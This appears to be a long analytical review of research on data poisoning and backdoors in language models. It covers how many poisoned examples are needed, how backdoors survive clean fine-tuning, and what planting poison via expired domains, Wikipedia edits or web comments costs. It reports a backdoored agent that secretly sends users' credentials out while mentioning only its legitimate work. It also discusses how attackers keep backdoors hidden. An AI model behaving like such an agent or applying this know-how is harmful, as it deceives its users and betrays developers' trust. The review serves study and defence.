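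Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, corpora above 260 billion tokens or fine-tuning sets above 100,000 examples. Anthropic said it was unclear how far the trend would continue in larger models. The researchers also chose simple backdoors, partly because they could measure them during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger.

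The researchers left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic fine-tuning. Both can matter a great deal. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no effect from 250 documents when they tried to plant a more demanding behaviour and tested for it after clean fine-tuning.

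## What changes the number of examples needed

Different attacks can need very different numbers of poisoned examples, even when the number for each barely depends on the training set's size. Souly and colleagues used 50 to 90 examples to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, and 250 documents to plant the gibberish backdoor in pretraining. Pallakonda and colleagues needed about a thousand examples to plant a hidden tool call. Some of the models that Hu and colleagues trained on 50,000 poisoned documents hardly ever did what the attacker wanted. Anthropic limited its summary of the 250-document result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

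### What the attacker wants the model to do

Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to act as a software agent, which completes tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Their trigger was the year in the system date. Once the year reached a chosen value, the agent issued the correct command and a second one that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. The agent mentioned only the legitimate work in its reply.

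The researchers trained the agent on between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests, which happened in 63 of the 161 runs. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when these made up nearly half of the training data, but it was often installed with about 1,000 or more.

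Poisoning a large share of the data is therefore not enough for this backdoor. The evidence that a constant number is enough is weaker, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The backdoor took hold in 2 of the 47 runs with less than 25% poison, 28 of the 65 with 25–45%, 12 of the 25 with 45–55%, and 21 of the 24 above that. Pallakonda and colleagues point to a dip in this trend, from 22 of 48 runs at 25–35% to 6 of 17 at 35–45%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Success rose with both the share and the number of poisoned conversations, and in this design the highest shares required a large number of them. Whether 1,000 poisoned conversations would still work among 100,000 clean ones is an open question.

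The threshold is also inexact, because the result can depend on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations differed only in their seed, and the backdoor fired on 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1% of triggered requests. The last two runs count as failures, although the one at 88.6% nearly passed. The final training losses of all four were within 0.007 of one another, so a developer watching the loss could not have told the runs apart.

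The hidden tool call took about ten times as many examples to teach as the change of language, but the difference in behavior may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies also used different models, fine-tuning methods, definitions of success and triggers. A trigger year that is one digit away from the years in the clean data is probably harder to single out than a string that appears nowhere else.

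Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, kept more of these conditions the same. They studied attacks without a trigger word, in which the poison makes a model insert chosen content, such as a name or a year, whenever it performs one task. They fine-tuned 108 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, and called an attack successful if at least 60% of the model's answers on the target task contained the content. The attacks succeeded 50 out of 72 times on two tasks with short answers, but only 3 out of 36 times on a task that required a long narrative.

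In the long narratives, the attacker's content was a small part of each poisoned answer. Sun and colleagues shortened the answers in eight of these attacks, kept every mention of the content, and retrained the models with three different seeds. With the same number of poisoned examples, the median gain in attack success rate was between 17 and 31 percentage points, depending on the seed. The shorter answers also had a higher density of the attacker's content, so either the length or the density could be the cause.

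Hu and colleagues found that the content of the poisoned text had an even larger effect. They pretrained models from scratch on a partly poisoned corpus, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They tested two ways of writing the poisoned documents, both at 0.1% of the corpus. Given 32 attempts at each triggered prompt, the largest model ran the command for 92.7% of prompts with one version and 3.2% with the other.

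### Triggers with several parts

A backdoor can also require several things to be present at once. Kaneko tested triggers made of one to ten fixed strings, all of which had to appear in the input. The training data also included inputs with only some of the strings, to which the model was supposed to respond normally. Kaneko trained on samples of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples, with five runs at each size, and recorded the smallest sample with which the model's error fell to 5%. That size grew with the number of strings, but each sample size tested was about three times the last, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how fast it grew.

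The number increases partly because the model has to learn that every part of the trigger matters. If the trigger consists of two strings, a model that has only seen them together cannot tell whether one alone would be enough. It needs near misses, which are normal examples that contain all but one part of the trigger. If the missing part is chosen at random each time, it takes three near misses on average before each of two parts has been missing at least once, and about 29 before each of ten parts has. These figures are the minimum needed to show that every part matters, and a language model may need many more.

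In another of Kaneko's experiments, each input was a sequence of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the trigger was a value of at least 512 at one secret position. A learner who knew the form of the rule could find the position from a few examples, because each labelled sequence rules out about half of the remaining wrong positions. After 11 sequences, the chance that any wrong position still fits is below 1%.

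Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters needed far more examples. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over triggered and untriggered sequences, so chance is 50%.

| Triggered sequences in training | Lowest accuracy of the four models | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 52% |
| 100 | 53% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 94% |

Kaneko mixed the sequences with nine times as much ordinary instruction data, so their share of the training set stayed the same as their number grew. Accuracy still rose from chance to about 90%, so the number of sequences mattered for this trigger, although it was in the thousands.

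### Learning rate, batches and order

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the developer's settings as well as the attacker's choices. In fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues changed a learning-rate multiplier, which scales the size of every adjustment to the model. When they lowered it from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

In the logistic regression example, the trigger's weight after one pass of gradient descent depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of poisoned examples. A learning rate 16 times lower would therefore require 16 times as many poisoned examples. The number needed actually rose 4.5-fold, so the calculation gives the right direction but overstates the increase.

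Sun and colleagues tested the same two quantities in another set of 72 models, using either 50 or 100 poisoned examples and two learning rates, one twice the other. They adjusted all of the model's weights, whereas in their main experiments they trained a small add-on. The table shows how many attacks reached the 60% mark.

| Poisoned examples | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
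| 50 | 0 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| 100 | 0 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

The attack's success depended on more than the product of the learning rate and the number of poisoned examples. With 50 examples, doubling the learning rate raised the number of successes, defined as an ASR of at least 60%, from zero to seven. Doubling the number of examples to 100 at the lower rate doubled the same product but produced no successes. The 60% threshold exaggerates this contrast, because the extra examples did raise ASR in five of nine settings, by up to 23 points, although the highest value was still only 28%. Even so, an attacker who knew how many examples work at one learning rate could fail completely at half that rate.

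The number of examples needed also depends on how they are spread across batches, if Souly and colleagues are right that poisoned examples teach a model less when many share a batch. In plain gradient descent, ten poisoned examples in a batch change the weights about ten times as much as one does. But many developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's adjustment by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If only poisoned examples affect a weight, ten of them together may change it hardly more than one would alone.

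Crowding of poisoned examples within batches is unlikely to be the main reason for the high threshold for the hidden tool call. Pallakonda and colleagues used batches of 32 conversations and two passes through the data. With 750 poisoned and 795 clean conversations, a typical batch contained about 16 poisoned ones, and training made about 97 adjustments to the model. With 750 poisoned and 3,181 clean conversations, a typical batch contained about six poisoned ones, and training made about 246 adjustments. The threshold did not fall below 750 in the second case, despite less crowding and more adjustments.

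The order of the examples matters partly because the learning rate usually changes during training. In the pretraining runs of Hu and colleagues, it fell a hundredfold along a smooth curve. Suppose the rate in the logistic example starts at 0.1 and falls in the same way, with no weight decay. If 250 poisoned examples all arrive in the first tenth of training, the trained model gives the attacker's answer with 96% probability. The probability is 92% if they are spread evenly throughout training, and only 55% if they all arrive in the last tenth, because each example then changes the model very little.

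Forgetting has the opposite effect, since early poison has the most time to fade. In the logistic example, with a constant learning rate and weight decay, poison was more effective when it arrived near the end. The best order for the attacker therefore depends on how quickly the learning rate falls and how quickly the model forgets. An attacker who plants web pages has little control over the order, and Hu and colleagues assume that the poisoned documents land at random positions in the corpus.

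### Larger models

Hu and colleagues give the clearest evidence on model size because they kept both the number and the share of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. The two triggers they tested were a family of ordinary file paths that contain a company's name and a rare string of characters that does not occur in normal text.

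The table shows results after all training, averaged over three runs, with the range in brackets. A prompt counts as a success if the agent runs the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

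Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it produces high success rates. In a single attempt, the file-path trigger worked 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of the time at the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. The average success rate rises with model size on either measure, although the ranges for the two smaller models overlap.

The smallest model also trained on about 167 tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest. Such a difference is unavoidable when models of different sizes train on the same corpus. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training.

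In most studies of fine-tuning, larger models tended to be more susceptible to poisoning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. Sun and colleagues ran the same 12 attacks once each on several models. Four attacks succeeded on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, six on one with 7 billion and seven on one with 14 billion. Seven succeeded on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and nine on one with 8 billion. These differences are small, and the pattern has exceptions, such as the attack by Wan and colleagues on a model's answers to every task.

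Model size could therefore be masking some dilution by clean data whenever models and corpora grow together. The effect in Hu and colleagues' results is large enough to make this a practical concern, at least for demanding backdoors.

### Training after the attack

The number of documents an attacker needs also depends on when one tests for the backdoor, because developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that simulated alignment training largely removed their backdoors. An attack that needs 250 documents to affect a freshly pretrained model may therefore need many more to affect the released version.

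The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived three later stages of training on clean data. The researchers trained each model on about 144,000 examples of instructions and command-line work, then on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on 200 command-line tasks. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack using the file-path trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

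Before the clean training, the backdoor's success rate averaged only 30.2%, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The model had not yet learned the format in which users give an agent instructions, so the backdoor had little chance to take effect. A developer who tested the model then could have found almost no sign of it. Hu and colleagues think that clean training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what the agent has learned about the trigger.

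The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason for their opposite results, but the number of poisoned documents is an obvious candidate. A 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the gibberish experiments. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller numbers with the rare-string trigger and the 4-billion-parameter model, with one run for each. The final success rate was 20.0% with about 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500.

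This fall is less steep than it looks, because 20.0% was the highest result of three runs at the full dose, which averaged 10.5%. The order of the results for the two smaller doses is probably noise, since 0.8% and 1.4% are about 8 and 14 successes in 1,000 prompts. But the same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so even 2,500 documents had an effect that lasted through all the clean training.

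Comparing the two studies by number of documents is also misleading, because the documents differ in length. The shares that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per poisoned document, while the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680. Measured in tokens, 2,500 of the short documents contain about as much poison as 250 of the long ones. Hu and colleagues found no effect with 250 documents, but these contained only about an eighth as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues that made that number well known.

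### The same number of documents in three corpora

Hu and colleagues also ran experiments in which the corpus grew with the model, to 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. These come closest to testing whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters for a backdoor that has to survive later training. The table combines them with the runs at smaller doses. Each row shows one run with the rare-string trigger, measured after the final stage.

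| Parameters | Corpus in tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

In the three runs with 50,000 documents, the middle-sized model is far more vulnerable than the other two. If the number of documents alone decided the outcome, success would be about equal in all three. If the share decided it, success would fall steadily from the smallest corpus to the largest, and if larger models were simply easier to poison, it would rise.

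That middle result, 20.8%, is also odd because the same size of model had lower results with more poisoning. When trained on 100 billion tokens with about 500,000 poisoned documents, it averaged 4.0% and never exceeded 9.4%. That was ten times as many poisoned documents as in the 20.8% run, and four times the share. Variation between runs is a likely explanation, because runs with identical settings differed widely elsewhere in the study.

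The five runs with 250 documents also cannot show whether the required number is constant or grows with the corpus, because every attack failed. These runs covered all three model sizes and shares from 0.0003% down to 0.00005%. They show only that the required number is above 250 for documents of this length and for this behaviour. Finding out how the number depends on corpus size would take several runs for each setting and models of one size trained on corpora of different sizes.

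### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Extra clean data can also reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. For example, the backdoor that Clarke and colleagues tied to a user's name appeared only after they added clean lists written for other users. A small regression model shows how this can happen.

The model predicts 1 for the attacker's behaviour and 0 for normal behaviour, using two features. One is the trigger, here the user's name, which has the value 1 when it is present. The other is the task that all the poisoned examples share, which has the value 3 when it is present, on the assumption that the task is more conspicuous than the name. The k poisoned examples have both features and the target 1. Another m clean examples have the task without the trigger and the target 0. If w is the trigger's weight and v the task's, training minimises

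k(w + 3v − 1)² + m(3v)² + Λ(w² + v²),

where Λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

w = k/(Λ + k[1 + 9Λ/(9m + Λ)]).

The model also outputs this w when an input contains the trigger but involves some other task. Clarke and colleagues tested their backdoor with such inputs.

With no clean examples, the term in square brackets equals 10 and the trigger's weight is only about 0.1. The trigger and the task always occur together in this case, so either could explain the attacker's behaviour, and the penalty puts more weight on the more conspicuous one, which is the task. Clean examples show that the task alone does not produce the behaviour. As m grows, the term shrinks towards 1 and the model attributes nearly all of the behaviour to the trigger.

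The table gives w for 100 poisoned examples. In the middle column, the penalty stays constant as the data grow. In the last column, the penalty grows in proportion to n = k + m, as happens when training minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty.

| Clean examples with the task, m | w with Λ = 10 | w with Λ = 0.01n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
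| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

More clean data of this kind only helps the attacker when the penalty is constant. With a growing penalty, the first hundred clean examples make the backdoor almost ten times stronger, but with 100,000 it is back to its original strength. Someone who compared only the first and last rows of that column would wrongly conclude that clean data had no effect.

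The clean examples also make the backdoor harder to notice. With Λ = 10, the model's output for the task without the trigger falls from 0.89 to 0.01 as m rises from 0 to 1,000. The near misses in Kaneko's experiments play a similar role, as do the clean conversations in the tool-call study, which each matched a poisoned one except for the date and the extra command.

Unrelated clean examples, which have neither feature, cannot separate the trigger from the task. In the regression, they change w only if adding them increases the penalty. With 100 poisoned examples, 100 contrasting ones and Λ = 0.01n, adding 10,000 unrelated examples lowers w from 0.96 to 0.34. This matches what Clarke and colleagues saw with unrelated instructions.

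The contrast that clean examples provide cannot fully replace poisoned examples. However many clean examples there are, w cannot exceed k/(k + Λ), where k is the number of poisoned examples. With Λ = 10, that limit is 0.91 for 100 poisoned examples, 0.5 for ten and 0.09 for one. This is consistent with the minimum that Clarke and colleagues observed.

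## Harms that still depend on the share

A backdoor planted with 250 documents leaves a model's ordinary output almost unchanged. An attacker who wants to spoil that ordinary output has to outweigh clean text on the inputs that clean text covers best. A larger clean corpus still hinders this attacker and some others.

### Damage to ordinary text prediction

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measures how a language model's predictions of clean text get worse as the share of poison in its pretraining data rises. The experiments used five models, with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, trained on about 9 to 40 billion tokens. The poison consisted of short chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the reply was either gibberish or French. Souly and colleagues used similar material to plant backdoors, but here the outcome is perplexity on clean text, with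 no trigger present. The damage is

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model)/(perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

If poison raises the perplexity from 20 to 21, Δ is 5%. The two models have the same design and train on the same total number of tokens, so each poisoned token also replaces a clean one.

The damage approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cηᵃ.

If a = 1, halving the poisoned share halves the damage, and if a = 2, it cuts the damage to a quarter. The fitted exponent was not a whole number. It started near 1, then fell during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of training, both a and C were higher for larger models.

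Each curve is fitted to models at about the same point in training, so the number of poisoned examples, k, and their share of the data, η, rise together, and a power of k would fit just as well. The argument for the share comes from theory. Training minimises an average loss over a mixture of clean and poisoned data, and when data are plentiful that average depends on η but not on k.

A model with one parameter, θ, shows what standard theory predicts. Suppose the loss is θ² on clean data and (θ − 1)² on poisoned data. Training minimises

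(1 − η)θ² + η(θ − 1)²,

which gives θ = η, so the loss on clean data rises from zero to η². The poison moves the parameter in proportion to η, but the clean loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small movement does very little damage. The paper proves that the exponent is generally 2 whenever the losses are smooth and the clean data determine a single best setting of the parameters nearby. The measured exponents therefore need another explanation.

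The paper's explanation is that rare examples carry much of the useful information. In its simplified regression model, the chance that a clean example has a size above t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner caps the influence of each example at a level τ. A low cap throws away information from the rare examples, and a high cap gives poisoned ones more influence. When there are plenty of data for each parameter, the damage is, apart from constants,

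(τ^(−(q − 1)) + ητ)².

The first term is the lost information and the second is the effect of the poison. The best cap balances them and leaves damage of order η^(2 − 2/q). When each parameter has only a few clean examples, the damage is of order τ^(−q) + ητ², and the best cap leaves damage of order η^(q/(q + 2)). For q = 2, the exponents of η are 1 and 0.5, and simulations of the regression model agreed with both.

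The exponents differ because clean data protect the parameters differently in the two cases. With plentiful data, every parameter receives some poison, but many clean examples dilute it. With scarce data, most parameters receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can badly distort a parameter it reaches. In that case, the share determines how many parameters are distorted but has little effect on the size of each error.

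Suppose that an attacker has 10,000 poisoned documents regardless of the corpus size, that they raise perplexity by 5% in a corpus of a million documents, and that C and a stay the same as the corpus grows. The table shows the damage the power law predicts for the two exponents above and for the smooth case.

| Documents in the corpus | Poisoned share | Damage if a = 0.5 | Damage if a = 1 | Damage if a = 2 |
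|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

The damage approaches zero in every column. To keep the damage at 5%, the attacker would need 100,000 documents in the second row and a million in the third, whatever the exponent. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model made up 0.00016% of its tokens. With a = 1, they would raise perplexity on clean text by less than 0.001%. This is consistent with the Kearns–Li bound on average error.

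In practice C changes, because a larger corpus means longer training. The paper proposes that training time acts like the cap in the regression model, since in a short run the model learns little about the directions in which the loss changes slowly. In one regime the paper describes, the damage is proportional to ηT^γ, where T is the training time and γ is between 0 and 1. If k is constant and the model goes through the corpus once at a steady learning rate, η falls as 1/n and T grows as n, so the damage shrinks as n^(γ − 1). With γ = 0.5, a corpus 100 times as large would reduce the damage to a tenth, rather than a hundredth. This calculation applies the formula beyond the late stage of training it describes, and the formula itself rests on several untested assumptions.

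The paper also warns that the measured law may not hold at very small shares, where the exponent for scarce data could apply instead. Poison at those shares might then do more damage than the fitted curve predicts.

### False claims about one subject

Some attackers want a model to repeat a falsehood about a subject that clean documents also discuss, such as the safety of a drug. Clean documents about football do nothing to correct it. The relevant share is therefore closer to

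k/(k + pn),

where p is the fraction of the corpus consisting of clean documents on the subject. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the false answer with this probability. It is the same calculation as for a backdoor trigger that also occurs in clean text.

Alber and colleagues (2025) tested attacks of this kind in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to write fake medical articles that contradicted accepted practice, for example by playing down the risks of an operation. They produced 5,000 articles per medical term, averaging 600 tokens each, and 50,000 articles cost less than $100. They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens, drawing 0.5% or 1% of the training text from the fake articles. They also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens.

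The study's best-known result comes from a much smaller dose. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the training data with misinformation increased harmful completions by 4.8% and left scores on standard benchmarks unchanged. If each article is 600 tokens long, 0.001% is about 520 articles in the smaller corpus and 1,750 in the larger one.

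Those articles could be most of the training documents on one subject and almost none of those on another. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a public training corpus, and found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medications were among the rarest. The table shows what share of the documents on a single subject 1,750 fake articles would make up, using invented numbers of clean documents. In the last column, the corpus is ten times larger, and so is the number of clean documents on the subject.

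| Clean documents on the subject | Fake share of documents on the subject | Fake share after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 26% | 3.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.4% | 0.35% |
| 500,000 | 0.35% | 0.035% |

The fake articles are 0.001% of the original corpus in every row. If the corpus grows but the added text never mentions the subject, the middle column still applies, and the same number of fake articles has the same effect. That might be the case for a drug that nobody writes about any more.

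To test this directly, an experimenter would hold the number of false documents constant and vary the number of true ones on the same subject. *Layer of Truth* (2025) has a related design. It continues a model's pretraining only on true and false statements of the same facts, of which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% are false. These percentages are therefore shares within the subject. But a ratio alone can't show whether ten false statements against ten true ones would have the same effect as a thousand against a thousand.

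The number of false documents matters too. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters was trained on documents about 40 false facts. The study's measure of belief rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. The runs did not vary the number of true documents, so they do not show how much competing evidence would have lowered the result.

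A count of true and false documents can also mislead when the false ones disagree with one another. Suppose half of the documents give the correct answer to a question and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. If all the false documents gave the same wrong answer, that answer would also get 50%. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) therefore compares the correct answer with all the wrong ones together. When the choice of wrong answer followed a rule the models could learn, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 5 percentage points above the neutral level to 7 below it, although the correct answer was still more likely than the wrong answer the rule selected. An attacker probably does more harm by repeating one consistent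 story than by planting the same number of scattered errors.

Another experiment compares poison that contradicts existing knowledge with poison that doesn't. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. They altered the reasoning in ten of them but kept the questions and the correct final answers. One version of the attack made the model recommend an invented chemistry textbook in 79% of relevant answers. Another taught it the false idea that only benzene-like structures are aromatic, which appeared in 43%. On questions about online privacy, the attack succeeded 69% of the time when it promoted a VPN company and 22% when it exaggerated the anonymity that VPNs provide.

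Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the false ideas had to compete with correct information from pretraining. Nothing in that data contradicts a recommendation for a book that doesn't exist. But distorting a concept may also be harder than inserting a name, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Keeping a backdoor hidden

The share can matter even when installing a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples. An attacker usually wants the backdoor to stay inactive without its trigger, and Pallakonda and colleagues found that this depended on the balance between poisoned and clean conversations.

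Models learned their hidden tool call in 63 training runs. In 36 of these runs, the poisoned conversations did not outnumber the clean ones, and 31 of the 36 models issued the malicious command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. In the other 27 runs, poisoned conversations were the majority, and only seven models stayed within that 2% limit. A difference this large would arise by chance about twice in a million. Many of these 27 models issued the command on more than 10% of ordinary requests, so a defender could catch them without knowing the trigger.

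Clean conversations probably help the attacker here as they did in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, by showing the model when not to act. But the boundary at equal numbers is not sharp. Five models leaked despite having enough clean data by this standard, and seven with too little did not. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of the poisoned share from that of the number of clean conversations, because runs with a poisoned majority tended to have fewer clean conversations. A few thousand clean conversations might be enough to hide the backdoor even if the poisoned ones outnumbered them.

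The behavior can also be more or less hidden. At normal settings, the study's main models issued the command on at most 0.6% of requests without the trigger. When the researchers made the models' word choices much more random, the rate rose to 2–4%, whereas a model trained only on the clean conversations never issued the command.

This limit matters mainly to an attacker who controls most of a fine-tuning set, such as the publisher of a model. Someone who plants a few hundred pages in a web corpus falls far short of a majority, unless almost all the documents that resemble the poisoned ones are also theirs.

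### What a poisoning rate alone can show

Many experiments report only a percentage. Chaudhari and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in their reasoning data and found that attack success rose from zero with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data was poisoned. The training set had 1,000 examples throughout, so we can't tell from this result whether the attack needs about 2% of the data or about 20 examples.

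The curve shows that the poison caused the behaviour and that 20 poisoned examples were enough for this model, task and training method. Fewer might also have been enough. Ten had already produced the textbook recommendation 79% of the time, so the second ten seem to have added little.

The curve can't show what would happen with 100,000 training examples, because the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data never varied independently. The attacker might need anywhere from 20 poisoned examples, if the attack takes a constant number, to 2,000, if it takes a constant share.

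Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked a larger set of 20,000 programming examples. They poisoned 200 of them, again 1%, to make the model import a fake software library when it wrote code for collecting data from websites. This worked 98% of the time. That result would be expected if either 1% of the data or ten examples were enough at any size. The two attacks also planted different behaviours. Poisoning just ten of the 20,000 examples would have been more informative, because success would have shown that this attack doesn't need 1% of the data.

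A rate also doesn't measure how often the model trains on each poisoned example. In the reasoning experiments, attack success rose steeply over the first few passes through the data and levelled off after three or four, although k and η stayed the same. The medical experiments also involved repetition. At a rate of 1%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on about 314 million tokens of misinformation, but 50,000 articles of 600 tokens contain 30 million. If each model drew on 50,000 articles, it trained on each one about ten times on average. To get the same exposure in a corpus without duplicates, an attacker would have to write roughly half a million articles.

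## What an attacker can place in a corpus, and what defenders must assume

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to get them there, usually without knowing which pages a developer will collect or keep. The practical difference between needing 250 documents and needing 0.1% of a corpus depends on how hard this is.

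### What $1,000 buys

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied large collections of captioned images. Publishers often distribute such a collection as a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some addresses are on domains that have expired, and whoever registers such a domain next controls the images that later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second.

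The table shows roughly how much of five collections an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. The shares are the paper's lower bounds, and the last column is each share multiplied by the size of the collection.

| Collection and year | Images | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub, 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M, 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
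| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

The newest collection looks about 30 times safer than the oldest when poisoning is measured as a share of the data, but the same money buys an attacker over a thousand times as many images in the newest one. If an attack needs a constant number of examples, the newest collection, which is larger, is the easier target.

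Carlini and colleagues also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged, because an attacker who buys a domain can't change them. The trained model put a chosen image in the attacker's category 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image more than 90% of the time.

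The researchers found no sign that anyone had used this method. After they warned the publishers, those of six collections added a digital fingerprint for each image, which lets users reject any file that has changed. The check also rejects images that have only been resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints.

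### Wikipedia's share of a corpus

Language-model developers usually take Wikipedia from periodic snapshots, so a malicious edit can enter the training data even if an editor removes it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and they expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

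Zhang and colleagues used this estimate to defend their assumption that an attacker could control 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus behind OLMo, an open language model, so they put the attainable share at up to 0.27%. The calculation treats a share of articles as a share of tokens, and the result depends heavily on the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a newer corpus. There, the same 6.5% of articles would be about 0.004% of the documents.

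English Wikipedia has several million articles, so 6.5% of them is hundreds of thousands. An attacker who needs 250 documents needs only a tiny part of that, and editing limits that would stop hundreds of thousands of changes might not stop 250.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web by posting comments on other people's pages. They followed a comment through three stages to estimate its chance of ending up in a training corpus.

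First, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. Next, they replaced existing comments in the stored pages with short questions and answers, and 71.9% of these remained after software had extracted the plain text. Finally, they applied the filters from Dolma 3, which remove pages that look like spam, are not in English or score poorly for quality. Of the pages that still contained the planted text, 5.5% survived. The overall chance is

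0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They posted only on their own test sites, so nobody knows how many real sites would have blocked the comments.

The estimate may be too high or too low. It counts every page without comments as a failed attempt. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, the chance would be about 4%, and roughly 6,300 pages would be enough. But in a larger sample, only 23% of the pages with comments had a form that didn't require an account, and the estimate ignores moderators and spam filters. The estimate also depends on one developer's filters.

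The comparison with 250 documents is doubtful because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. Matching their 420,000 poisoned tokens would take about 8,400 comments, which would require more than six million attempts at the 0.13% success rate.

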